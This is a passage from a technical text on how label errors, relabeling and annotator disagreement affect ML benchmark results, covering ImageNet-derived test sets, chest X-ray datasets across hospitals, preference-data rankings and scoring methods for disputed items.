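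The evidence suggests that the drop comes mostly from which photographs entered ImageNet-V2, and that single-label scoring exaggerates it by an amount nobody has measured precisely. Relabeling both sets with the same annotators, suggestions and guidelines would give a usable B and D.

### Label errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Wrong labels are another possible cause of a drop in accuracy on new photographs. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six test sets that use ImageNet's classes, without relabeling the images. They took two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and kept the images on which both gave the same answer. If that shared answer differs from the recorded label, the label may well be wrong.

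On ImageNet-V2, the two models agreed on 6,801 photographs, and their shared answer contradicted the label on 11.15% of them. Sometimes both models are wrong together, so the team subtracted the rate at which their shared answer was wrong on the old validation photographs, using ReImageNet's labels and the same classes. That rate was 4.74%, which leaves 6.41% of the 6,801 photographs, or 436.

| Test set | Pictures | Shared answer wrong, validation set | Shared answer contradicts label, this set | Estimated wrong labels, at least |
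|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a classifier) | 7,500 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 30,000 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 18,574 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 (2.3%) |
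| CounterAnimal (animals in unusual surroundings) | 13,334 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 (2.2%) |

These are lower bounds only if the models behave the same way on the new images as on the old ones, which Volkov and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption is doubtful for test sets designed to confuse models. If a rough sketch misleads both models into the same wrong answer, the method counts a correct label as an error.

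The two rates also come from different kinds of labels. On the validation photographs, ReImageNet accepts any valid class, so a model that names a second object is scored as correct. ImageNet-V2 records one label per photograph, so when both models name a second object, the method counts this as a possible label error even though the recorded label is valid.

People have checked labels in two of these sets. By Guo's count, people relabeling ImageNet-V2 rejected 11.9% of its labels. For ImageNet-A, one annotator who saw no model answers rejected 10% of the 140 labels they could decide on (95% interval 5% to 16%). Both figures are above the estimated minimum, so the bounds hold for these two sets. But neither is clearly higher than the 11.1% that Guo finds for the old validation set with ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues conclude that derived test sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors,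 but the human checks of these two sets support only the claim that they inherit errors. Label errors are also an unlikely explanation for the drop on ImageNet-V2, since they seem to be about as common there as in the old validation set.

### Test sets made from models' mistakes

Choosing photographs can concentrate label errors even when nobody changes a label. Researchers often build a harder test set by keeping the pictures that current models get wrong. This keeps hard pictures, but it also keeps mislabeled ones, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

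Guo used 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels to apply such filters to the old validation photographs and to ImageNet-V2. The table shows the share of the remaining photographs with wrong labels, according to ReImageNet for the validation set and Anzaku and colleagues' relabeling for ImageNet-V2.

| Photographs kept | Validation set | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 28% | 27% |
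| At least 50 of 66 classifiers are wrong | 42% | 43% |
| All 66 are wrong | 61% | 67% |

The share of wrong labels after filtering is

θ = πc / f,

where π is the share before filtering, c is the share of wrongly labeled photographs that survive the filter, and f is the share of all photographs that survive. When all 66 classifiers must fail, about 21% of the wrongly labeled validation photographs survive but only 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. Overall 3.7% survive, and 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.037 is roughly the 61% in the table (the small difference is rounding). On the validation set, each halving of the number of survivors multiplies the error rate by about 1.4.

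Another 26% of the survivors are correctly labeled but not necessarily hard, because they show several labeled objects and a classifier may have named a different one. Someone building a hard test set wants correctly labeled images of one kind of object that every classifier gets wrong, and only 11% of the survivors fit that description.

Some of the difficulty comes from the images themselves, though. Guo took the 5,735 validation photographs that at least 50 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that show only the labeled class according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. A separate group of 36 models averaged 22% on the 5,735 and 44% on the 444. Removing doubtful labels doubled their accuracy but left it well below their 79% average on the full validation set.

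Published test sets differ in how often their labels are wrong. Of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, the set built from CLIP's mistakes, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A has no such excess of errors, probably in part because the classifier used to filter its images could choose among only 200 classes. People then selected clear pictures of single objects. When Guo applied a similar 200-class filter to the validation photographs, 24% of the remaining photographs had wrong labels, compared with the 60% predicted by the trend from other filters.

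In the two-by-two comparison, filtering for images that models get wrong changes the images and keeps the old labels, but it also makes the disagreement set a much larger share of the test set. Relabeling then affects the filtered set much more than the original, so the interaction between images and labels can be large even though the photographs came from the same pool.

### Effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard

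Because relabeling affects a filtered set so strongly, it can change conclusions about robustness. Guo fitted an accuracy line relating ImageNet validation accuracy to ImageNet-Hard accuracy for 67 supervised classifiers, then measured how far 22 image-text models, which did not learn from ImageNet's labels, lay from it.

With the original answers, their average effective robustness was −3.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to −3.2). With corrected answers, it was +2.1 (1.5 to 2.7). Read plainly, the models went from less robust than the line predicts to more robust. But the two halves of ImageNet-Hard give very different results:

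| Pictures | Source of corrections | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet half | ReImageNet's annotators | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Sketches, ObjectNet and other sources | two multimodal models | +6.5 | +14.7 |
| Whole test set | both | −3.7 | +2.1 |

The ImageNet half has 5,890 pictures and the other sources have 5,090. The weighted average of −12.5 and +6.5 is −3.7, which matches the result for the whole set. Corrections raise both figures, and their average happens to cross zero. If the human corrections applied and the other sources stayed at +6.5, the average would be about −1.5, so the change of sign depends on the models' corrections.

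The corrections outside the ImageNet half are less reliable. Two multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each of these pictures, and Guo added a new answer when both rejected the label and named the same class. The judges chose from short lists that three classifiers, one of them an image-text model, had helped generate. This could favor similar models. Leaving the three classifiers out of the comparison hardly matters (the average goes from −3.9 to +1.9), but it does not remove an advantage for models that resemble them. Guo also used lenient scoring, keeping the original answers alongside the new ones.

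The −12.5 is also hard to interpret. CLIP is an image-text model, so a test set built from its mistakes puts similar models at a disadvantage. If CLIP recognized an object but the label was wrong, the picture stayed in the test set and would count against any similar model that also recognized the object. Guo suggests this may be why corrections help image-text models most, but has not tested it.

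The corrected line still uses the old validation labels on its horizontal axis, so it compares A with D, which changes both the images and the labeling rule. SigLIP2-g gained more from relabeling than DINOv3 did even on the same images, so some of the 5.8-point rise may not reflect robustness to new images. Using corrected labels on both axes would compare B with D and remove that part of the rise.

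Guo's result is good evidence that label errors can reverse a robustness finding. But it only weakly supports the claim that image-text models are robust on ImageNet-Hard, because they are still 8.4 points below the accuracy line on the half with human corrections.

### What unlabeled photographs cannot show

Relabeling is expensive, but the label part cannot be worked out from the new photographs alone without further assumptions, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose someone knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new photographs except their labels. They can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if their assumptions about the change leave exactly one possible p(y|x), the probability of each label given the photograph.

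The earlier example of invented portable computers shows why. The first team of annotators labeled 50 slim machines and 50 bulky ones, and called 80% of the slim machines and 20% of the bulky ones "notebook". We now have 100 new, unlabeled photographs, 68 of slim machines and 32 of bulky ones, and want to find the accuracy on them of a classifier that always answers "notebook".

- If the labeling habits are the same and slim machines have become more common, the accuracy is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 61%.
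- If notebooks have become more common and each kind of machine looks as it did before, 80% of the machines must be notebooks, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The accuracy is 80%.
- If the second team labels them, and picks each word half the time, the accuracy is 50%.

All three cases are consistent with the same unlabeled photographs. The first two are covariate shift and label-proportion shift. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair to show that no single method can be right about both.

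They also developed a practical method that often works. It sets a confidence threshold so that, on labeled old data, the share of answers with confidence below the threshold equals the model's error rate. The share below that threshold on new data is the predicted error rate. In tests on several kinds of shift, including ImageNet-V2, the predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

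But if annotators relabel the old photographs, the model's answers and confidence do not change, so the method predicts no change in accuracy. That prediction would be about right for EVA-02, whose accuracy hardly changed on ReImageNet, but wrong for GPT-5.4, which gained 5 points. The method's success on other shifts relies on an assumption about how confidence relates to correct answers, and a new labeling rule can break that assumption even when the images stay the same.

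Annotators can estimate C and D by labeling just 1,000 randomly chosen new photographs under both rules. For a model that is right 75% of the time, each estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The estimate of the difference between C and D is usually more precise, because both come from the same photographs. The hard part is applying the old rule faithfully, since the original workers are gone and their instructions only partly describe how they labeled.

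### When a missing variable changes p(y|x)

p(y|x) can change even when the labeling rule stays the same. In tables of data about people, this can happen because the table leaves out a variable. Liu and colleagues studied tabular data and argued that benchmarks had concentrated on covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also examines changes in p(y|x) in tabular data, using 7,650 pairs of places in three real-world datasets, including one on income. It notes that the distribution of missing variables can differ between places, and uses written background information about each place to help compensate for them.

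Suppose a model predicts from people's jobs and schooling whether they earn more than $50,000, and the table does not record working hours. Let z be the missing variable. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x).

In a hypothetical example, 80% of full-time nurses with a certain degree earn more than $50,000, and 20% of part-time ones do, but the data don't record who works full time. In a region where 70% of nurses with this degree work full time, the correct prediction is that 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them earn more than $50,000. In a region where 30% work full time, it is 38%. The probability of the label given the same recorded facts differs between the regions, even though "earns more than $50,000" means the same in both and every label can be correct.

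Relabeling would not help here, because the labels were never in dispute. The remedy is to record working hours or collect labeled data from the second region. If the labeling rule changed, the remedy is to decide which rule the test should follow. To tell the cases apart, annotators can label the same examples under both rules. If the labels change, the rule has changed. If they stay the same and p(y|x) still differs between the two datasets, a variable missing from the model's inputs probably differs.

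Photographs can have missing variables too. The sidewinder from Utah looks nearly identical to the Saharan horned viper. If one collection of such pictures came mostly from Utah and another mostly from North Africa, nearly identical photographs would have different correct labels in the two collections, even though both sets of annotators followed the same definitions. Chest X-rays from different hospitals may have both problems, since hospitals can differ in their patients and in how they label images.

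## When annotators or institutions disagree

The relabelings described so far give each photograph a new answer or a set of accepted answers, but sometimes careful annotators can't agree on either. For example, one radiologist may report pneumonia from a hazy patch on a chest X-ray while another sees a normal lung. If the test set records only the first opinion, a model that predicts a normal lung loses a point. Whether it should lose that point depends on why the radiologists disagree.

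### Sources of disagreement

Some apparent disagreement comes only from asking for a single answer, as with the cluttered desk, and a set of accepted labels settles it. When one person accepts an answer that another rejects, there are several possible causes:

| Cause | Typical evidence | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator fails items with obvious answers and contradicts earlier answers | Replacing the annotator or giving the votes less weight |
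| Missing expertise | Experts agree with one another and overrule non-experts, who may be unanimous | Asking experts |
| Ambiguous input | Even experts waver when they see the item again, and more votes do not settle it | A better image or more context |
| Vague instructions | Disagreement gathers at one class boundary and shrinks after a clarification | Rewriting the definition |
| Different judgments | Each annotator is consistent and has reasons that others find acceptable | Choosing whose judgment counts, or keeping all of them |

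*Human label variation* is the disagreement that remains when everyone has understood the task and answered with care. A dataset from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) shows how repeat ratings can separate it from carelessness. Native speakers judged whether 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were sexist, with the same three annotators labeling every comment in a dialect. Every annotator was right at least 95% of the time on 450 hidden test items with clear answers. When 96 comments came up a second time, annotators repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time. Yet annotators disagreed on 34.1% of all comments.

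Suppose the annotators were interchangeable, so that on a given comment each had the same probability p of answering "sexist". One annotator who saw the comment twice would give two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Three annotators would split with probability

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

Splits should then be one and a half times as common as self-contradictions, even if p varies from comment to comment. Annotators contradicted themselves 6.6% of the time, so we would expect splits on about 10% of comments. The other 24 percentage points of splits must come from lasting differences between annotators, unless the annotators remembered many of the repeated comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist, and another called 55% sexist.

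Unlike repeat ratings, annotators' reasons help show whether such differences come from vague instructions or from different judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. They then reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own. A label that its own annotator rejects on review is presumably a mistake, while one that the other annotators also find reasonable is better evidence of human label variation.

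More votes help distinguish a few stray answers from lasting disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite earlier work on the same kind of sentence pairs, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. But more votes cannot make up for annotators' lack of expertise, as with labeling ImageNet's animals.

### Testing chest X-ray models across hospitals

Hospitals can disagree too. Cohen and colleagues wanted to know why models that read chest X-rays do worse on images from other institutions. They used four large collections, with more than 200,000 X-rays after keeping one frontal view per patient:

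- NIH, from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland
- PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain
- CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital in California
- MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, with two sets of labels from two different programs

Most of the labels came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for findings, although physicians had labeled part of PadChest by hand. Cohen and colleagues matched 18 findings across the collections. They trained three networks on each collection, averaged their outputs, and tested the averaged predictions on every collection that had the relevant label. They also tested on three smaller or relabeled sets.

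Their measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the model's threshold or on how common the finding is, so label-proportion shift alone cannot lower it.

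| Finding | How well models transferred |
|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, edema (fluid in the lungs), effusion (fluid around them) | Best |
| Collapsed lung tissue, consolidation, emphysema, hernia, lung opacity | Reasonably well |
| Pneumonia | The NIH model did poorly, and other models did poorly on NIH but well elsewhere |
| Fracture | Every model did very poorly on a hand-labeled set of NIH images |
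| Infiltration | Worst, with an inverted pattern between NIH and PadChest |

A model trained on all the collections together did best on nearly every test. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which included images from the same hospitals as the test images, so the result is not evidence that the model generalizes better.

They argue that the labels, not the images, caused the poor transfer. If only the images had shifted, they would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest gave very uneven results. This is suggestive, but an image shift can affect some findings more than others. An enlarged heart fills much of the image, whereas a fracture can be a thin line that a different scanner or a smaller image file blurs away.

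### The same X-rays with different labels

Relabeled images give more direct evidence because the pixels stay the same. Radiologists had labeled some of the NIH images again for two other datasets, known as Kaggle and Google after their publishers. Cohen and colleagues compared the labels using F1, which for two sets of labels is

F1 = 2 × images positive in both / (images positive in the first + images positive in the second).

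For pneumonia, F1 between NIH and Kaggle was only 10%, partly because the definitions differed. Kaggle's radiologists had marked lung opacity, a much broader category, and Cohen and colleagues also used that label for pneumonia. In the samples for their main experiment, 0.5% of the NIH X-rays and 32% of Kaggle's are positive for pneumonia. If one label applied to 2% of a set of images and another to 32%, F1 could not exceed 12% even if the broader label covered every case of the narrower one.

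The comparison between Kaggle and Google is fairer, since both had radiologists look for opacity. The F1 between their labels was 73%, so the labels differed considerably even for the same images and nominally the same finding. Google's three readers also did not all agree on opacity for 10% of images.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that better labeling software would solve the problem, because the two programs that labeled the Boston reports disagreed on at most 0.6% of definite answers for any finding. They instead blame differences between radiologists, including over what is worth reporting. However, two programs can agree because they make the same mistakes.

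### When models agree but score badly

Cohen and colleagues also measured how often models trained at different hospitals agreed with one another, using Cohen's κ (named after a different Cohen). They first rescaled each model's output so that its best threshold on the test set fell at 50%, which ruled out miscalibration as a cause of disagreement. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points had a κ of 0.75 to 0.86, which is about the highest agreement to expect between models. Some pairs of models from different hospitals both had a high AUC but a low κ, while others agreed with each other but had a low AUC.

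Both results can hold because AUC compares a model with the labels, while κ compares it with another model. Suppose two models each give the right answer for 90% of X-rays with a finding and 90% of those without it, and make their mistakes independently. If half the X-rays show the finding, κ is 0.64. If only a tenth do, κ is 0.39, because the models now agree mostly that the finding is absent, which they would also often do by chance. Cohen and colleagues found poor agreement on rare findings, so a low κ does not prove that two models learned different definitions.

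High agreement between models with low AUC fits a label shift better. Two models that have learned to detect opacity will agree and still do badly on labels based on a narrower definition of pneumonia. But they could also agree and do badly because they miss the same faint signs.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues used one network with a separate output for each finding in each dataset, and added a penalty that pushed the outputs for the same finding toward the same weights. The weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still did not merge, so the same image features counted differently toward these findings depending on the dataset. Different labeling rules would produce this result, but differences in the images could also contribute.

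### Going back to the radiologists

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same four collections and found clear evidence that the images differ between them. A network given only the pixels identified which collection an X-ray came from with a sensitivity of 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. It could presumably use text printed on the image, the scanner's characteristics or the way each hospital processed its files.

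They also trained seven kinds of network on each collection, this time to predict six labels (five findings and "no finding"). The table gives the average AUC for one of these networks, DenseNet-161. ChestX-ray14 is the NIH collection.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
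| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The same program had labeled the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images in this study, but models barely transferred between the two. Models transferred much better from PadChest to ChestX-ray14, even though those datasets come from different countries and differ in language and labeling software. Different software therefore cannot be the main reason for the failures. The individual figures are noisy, though. Each network was trained only once, and from MIMIC-CXR to PadChest, DenseNet-161 scored 0.49 while another network scored 0.86. It is also odd that averages including enlarged hearts and effusions were near chance, because Cohen and colleagues found that these two findings transferred best. Differences in how each team prepared images and trained its models may explain some of this discrepancy.

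Rafferty and Rajan then asked two board-certified radiologists to review 120 X-rays from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 per label. Each radiologist accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one accepted 35% and the other 15%. The sample contains far more positive labels than a random one would, so the share of labels they rejected is not the error rate for either collection as a whole.

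The original reports showed that many of the errors came from the labeling software. Among the CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the report supported the radiologists' answer in 64 of 70 cases. In MIMIC-CXR it did so in 61 of just over 70. In one case, the first radiologist wrote that there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software found the word and recorded pneumonia. The later radiologists agreed with the first, and only the label was wrong. This is evidence that better labeling software would help.

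The low acceptance of "lung cancer" labels (15% to 40%) needs more cautious interpretation, because the original label in both collections was "lung lesion". Rafferty and Rajan treated it as lung cancer on a radiologist's advice, so a reader could reject "lung cancer" for an X-ray that shows a lesion.

The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images, where one accepted the label and the other rejected it. In 40 of these 47 cases, the one who rejected the label saw no abnormality or could not make out the finding, which Rafferty and Rajan attribute to image quality. If the radiologists had reread the same images a month later, comparing each one's two readings would have shown how much of the disagreement came from individual inconsistency and how much from different standards.

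The studies show that p(y|x) differs between chest X-ray datasets, since the same images received different labels, but not that labels cause more of the failure than images do. Testing that would require the two-by-two comparison from the previous section, with one panel of radiologists labeling images from two hospitals under a single rule. Cohen and colleagues suggest naming a prediction after its training data, as in "NIH pneumonia". They also warn that retraining a model on a hospital's own labels may only teach it that hospital's labeling habits.

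### Choosing different annotators

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much the choice of annotators can change a ranking of models. It uses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. For each comparison, two crowd workers and two screened experts said which answer they preferred or called it a tie. Jha took a majority label from each pair of annotators and ranked the models by their share of wins.

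The experts and the crowd named opposite winners in 29.8% of comparisons, yet their overall rankings were identical. The 29.8% depends heavily on how Jha broke ties within each pool, because the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Other tie-breaking rules gave rates as low as 2.5%. In the 2,885 comparisons that needed no tie-breaking, because the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the experts and the crowd named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of that 9.2% may not reflect a difference between experts and crowd workers, since two pairs of experts would sometimes disagree as well.

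The ranking survived because reversals in a model's favor mostly canceled those against it. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighboring models swap places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If it follows a normal distribution,

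chance that a pair swaps = Φ(−gap / 2.6).

For K evenly spaced models there are K − 1 neighboring pairs, so the chance of at least one swap is about

1 − [1 − Φ(−gap / 2.6)]^(K − 1).

Squeezing more models into the same range of win rates gives:

| Models | Gap between neighbors | One pair swaps | At least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
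| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

With more models, the gaps between them are smaller and more pairs could swap, so the risk rises quickly. Jha gets almost the same figures (28% for six models, 86% for ten). Jha also resampled the comparisons, and the order changed 28% of the time, which supports the six-model figure.

That support is weaker than it looks. The six real models were unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps, the formula gives about 61%, more than twice the resampled figure. The formula also treats the pairs as independent and relies on changes measured for only six models. So 86% is a rough estimate for a hypothetical ranking of ten models. Still, an unchanged ranking of a few well-separated models is little evidence that a crowded ranking would also stay unchanged.

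### Ways to score a disputed item

Suppose five radiologists, A to E, read one X-ray. C, D and E diagnose pneumonia, and A and B don't. Model 1 gives pneumonia a 95% probability and predicts that all five will say yes. Model 2 gives it a 60% probability and predicts that A, B and C will say yes and D and E will say no.

**Majority vote** gives a point if the model's answer matches the most common vote:

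score = 1(model's answer = majority answer).

**Distance to the vote distribution** compares the share of votes qₖ for each answer k with the model's probability rₖ. The simplest version is the Manhattan distance,

distance = Σₖ |qₖ − rₖ|,

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. For Model 1 it is |0.6 − 0.95| + |0.4 − 0.05| = 0.70.

**Per-annotator error** is the share of the a annotators whose vote the model predicts wrongly. If tⱼ is the vote of annotator j and uⱼ the prediction,

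error = (1/a) Σⱼ 1(tⱼ ≠ uⱼ).

**Expected credit** weighs the votes by reliability. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, designed it for people's ratings of AI systems' answers. Like the Dawid–Skene method behind ReaL, it estimates how often each annotator gives each rating when the answer's true quality is c, and from this the probability γ_c that c is the true quality. The Dawid–Skene method then usually picks the most probable value. STABLEVAL keeps the probabilities and awards

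credit = Σ_c γ_c v(c),

where v(c) is the value of quality level c, such as 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for right.

In the example, suppose that A and B are right 70% of the time and C, D and E 60%, and that pneumonia is as likely as not before the votes. The odds that "pneumonia" is right are then

(0.6/0.4)³ × (0.3/0.7)² = 0.62,

which is a probability of 38%. Dawid–Skene would round this down and give no credit. The four scores are:

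| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (higher is better) | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to the votes (lower is better) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Per-annotator error (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected credit (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Majority vote and expected credit give both models the same score because both answer "pneumonia". Model 2 predicts the distribution of votes perfectly but gets four of the five individual votes wrong, because it assigns the right number of yes votes to the wrong radiologists.

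### Does STABLEVAL preserve disagreement?

STABLEVAL, which Bonagiri and colleagues present as a way to treat disagreement as information, assumes that every answer has one true quality. Its fractional credits express doubt about what that quality is, and as votes accumulate, the doubt disappears even if annotators remain split. If 50 equally reliable radiologists, each right 60% of the time, voted 30 to 20 for pneumonia, the odds in favor of pneumonia would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The credit would be 0.98, even though 40% of the radiologists voted against pneumonia. The method is therefore closer to cautious adjudication than to a record of different judgments.

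STABLEVAL is meant to produce a ranking that changes little when some annotators drop out. On MT-Bench, where 65 people compared answers from six chatbots, the standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. On two datasets with only two systems each, the rankings did not change under any of the three methods. On a small medical set with two annotators, STABLEVAL was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.50 for the other two.

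In simulations with five votes per item, where the truth is known, Dawid–Skene estimated the systems' scores most accurately and gave rankings as stable as STABLEVAL's. Most of the benefit over majority vote therefore seems to come from weighting annotators by reliability, with little added by keeping the fractions.

### How many votes a distribution needs

A handful of votes is a poor guide to what people in general would say. If 60% of radiologists would report pneumonia, the best prediction a model can give is exactly 60%. But if five radiologists are chosen at random, often four or only two of the five will report it, and the model's average distance from their votes is 0.33. With 50 votes, it falls to 0.11. A distance score is hard to interpret without the lowest average distance that a model could achieve with that number of votes.

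CIFAR-10H, released in 2019, has about 50 human judgments for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The images are small and blurry, so people can be unsure whether one shows a cat or a dog. With that many judgments per image, researchers can check whether a model is uncertain about the same images as people are. More common datasets have three to five votes per item, so researchers can make this comparison only on average over many items.

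The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, organized by Leonardelli and colleagues, scored models on how well they predicted the distribution of annotators' votes and, in a separate task, each annotator's answer. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another.

Two of them used rating scales, for which the Manhattan distance works badly because it ignores how far apart two ratings are. In one item, a character named Steve says "hi" and gets "hi" in reply. Four people rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. A model that puts all its probability on 2 has a Manhattan distance of 1.5, and one that puts it all on 6 is only slightly worse, at 2.0. The organizers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the votes. For the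 prediction of 2, half the probability has to move down one step and a quarter has to move up one step, which gives a distance of 0.75. The prediction of 6 has a distance of 4.25.

The three highest-ranked teams all predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined the predictions into a distribution. This worked best where a few people had labeled everything. On the sentence pairs, which four annotators labeled, the best error rate was 12%, compared with 35% for always giving the most frequent answer. On irony, which had 506 annotators, the best error rate was 29%, compared with 32% for the most frequent answer. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the results do not show whether a model could predict a new annotator's answers.

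The choice of score can also change how models rank. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in a 2023 competition on detecting sexist tweets, the team that ranked first on majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organizers scored predictions against the annotators' votes.

### One defensible label or all the votes

One argument for adjudicating is that much disagreement is plain error. If software extracts a pneumonia label from a report that ruled out pneumonia, the label is wrong, and a distribution that includes it rewards models for predicting the mistake. Discussion can settle other cases, as when one panelist noticed the bridge that identified a yellow car as a taxi. Many systems also have to act on a single answer, just as a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Whether the patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on how many radiologists would say so. A vote distribution isn't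 neutral either, since replacing experts with crowd workers changes it just as it changes the majority label.

The case for keeping annotators' individual votes is strongest where careful people continue to disagree and no later fact could prove either side wrong. They may disagree, for example, about whether a religious comment about women's dress is sexist. Adjudicating that question means adopting one group's standard, and a majority label hides that anyone chose one. Majorities from small panels are also unstable. If 60% of people would answer yes, two panels of five reach the same majority only 57% of the time, so a model's answer can be marked wrong because of who happened to be on the panel.

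Annotator disagreement may limit what any model can score. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, trained models to detect tweets that leave part of an argument unstated, using five annotator votes per tweet. F1 on the majority labels leveled off around 0.67 for every fine-tuned model, regardless of the amount of data. A model that predicted the votes captured disagreement better at the same F1.

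The better choice depends on what the test is for. If it measures whether a model finds fractures, one label is appropriate, preferably confirmed by a later scan. Cohen and colleagues note that their study had only the labels, not the patients' outcomes. If the test is about identifying animals, experts should settle what they can and count the remaining photographs as unclear, rather than average guesses about the species. Most ImageNet disputes are of this kind or concern class definitions that somebody has to choose.

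If the test measures whether a model's confidence matches human uncertainty, it needs the distribution of many votes on each item. If it helps a website decide which comments to remove, it needs each annotator's answers, so that the site can see which annotators the model agrees with. This information also matters when language models grade other models' answers. Jha tested three such graders, and all agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A report that a grader "agrees with humans" 80% of the time should therefore specify whether those humans were experts or a crowd.

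Annotators' individual votes are worth publishing because nobody can recover them from a majority label. Jha considered four preference datasets but could use only two. Of the others, one had no items rated by more than one person, and the other included only combined scores.

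## Retraining models on revised labels

If EVA-02 repeats rejected labels because it learned them from ImageNet's training set, a model trained on better labels should repeat them less often. Retraining would therefore test this explanation and might also fix the problem.

Almost any improvement in training raises accuracy on both the old and the new labels, so a rise in both is weak evidence that a model has stopped following the old rule. A model that stops following it should also lose points on the old labels where the two sets disagree. ReImageNet's annotators rejected the old label for 8.6% of the scored photographs. If a model switches from the rejected label to an accepted one on a tenth of those photographs, it gains 0.86 points on the new labels and loses 0.86 on the old ones. Better training labels will probably also help on undisputed photographs, which could hide the loss. Stronger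 evidence would be a rise in new-label accuracy larger than the accuracy line predicts from the change in old-label accuracy.

### A loss that allows several answers

Beyer and colleagues tried two changes to ImageNet training, one to the loss and one to the data. A classifier computes a score zₖ for each class k. Standard training turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and penalizes a low probability for the recorded label y:

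pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), loss = −log p_y.

The probabilities add up to 1, so "mouse" and "desk" have to compete. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

σ(zₖ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)), loss = −Σₖ [tₖ log σ(zₖ) + (1 − tₖ) log(1 − σ(zₖ))],

where tₖ is 1 if class k is among the photograph's labels and 0 if it is not. If "mouse" and "desk" both have a score of 4 and every other score is very low, softmax gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The sigmoid gives each 0.98.

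However, the training photographs still had one label each. For a photograph of a desk labeled "mouse", the sigmoid loss counts "desk" as a wrong answer, as softmax does. If half of all such photographs are labeled "mouse" and half "desk", both losses are lowest when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The sigmoid loss allows more than one correct label per photograph but doesn't add the missing labels, so any gain from the loss alone is hard to attribute to them.

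### Removing labels that a model rejects

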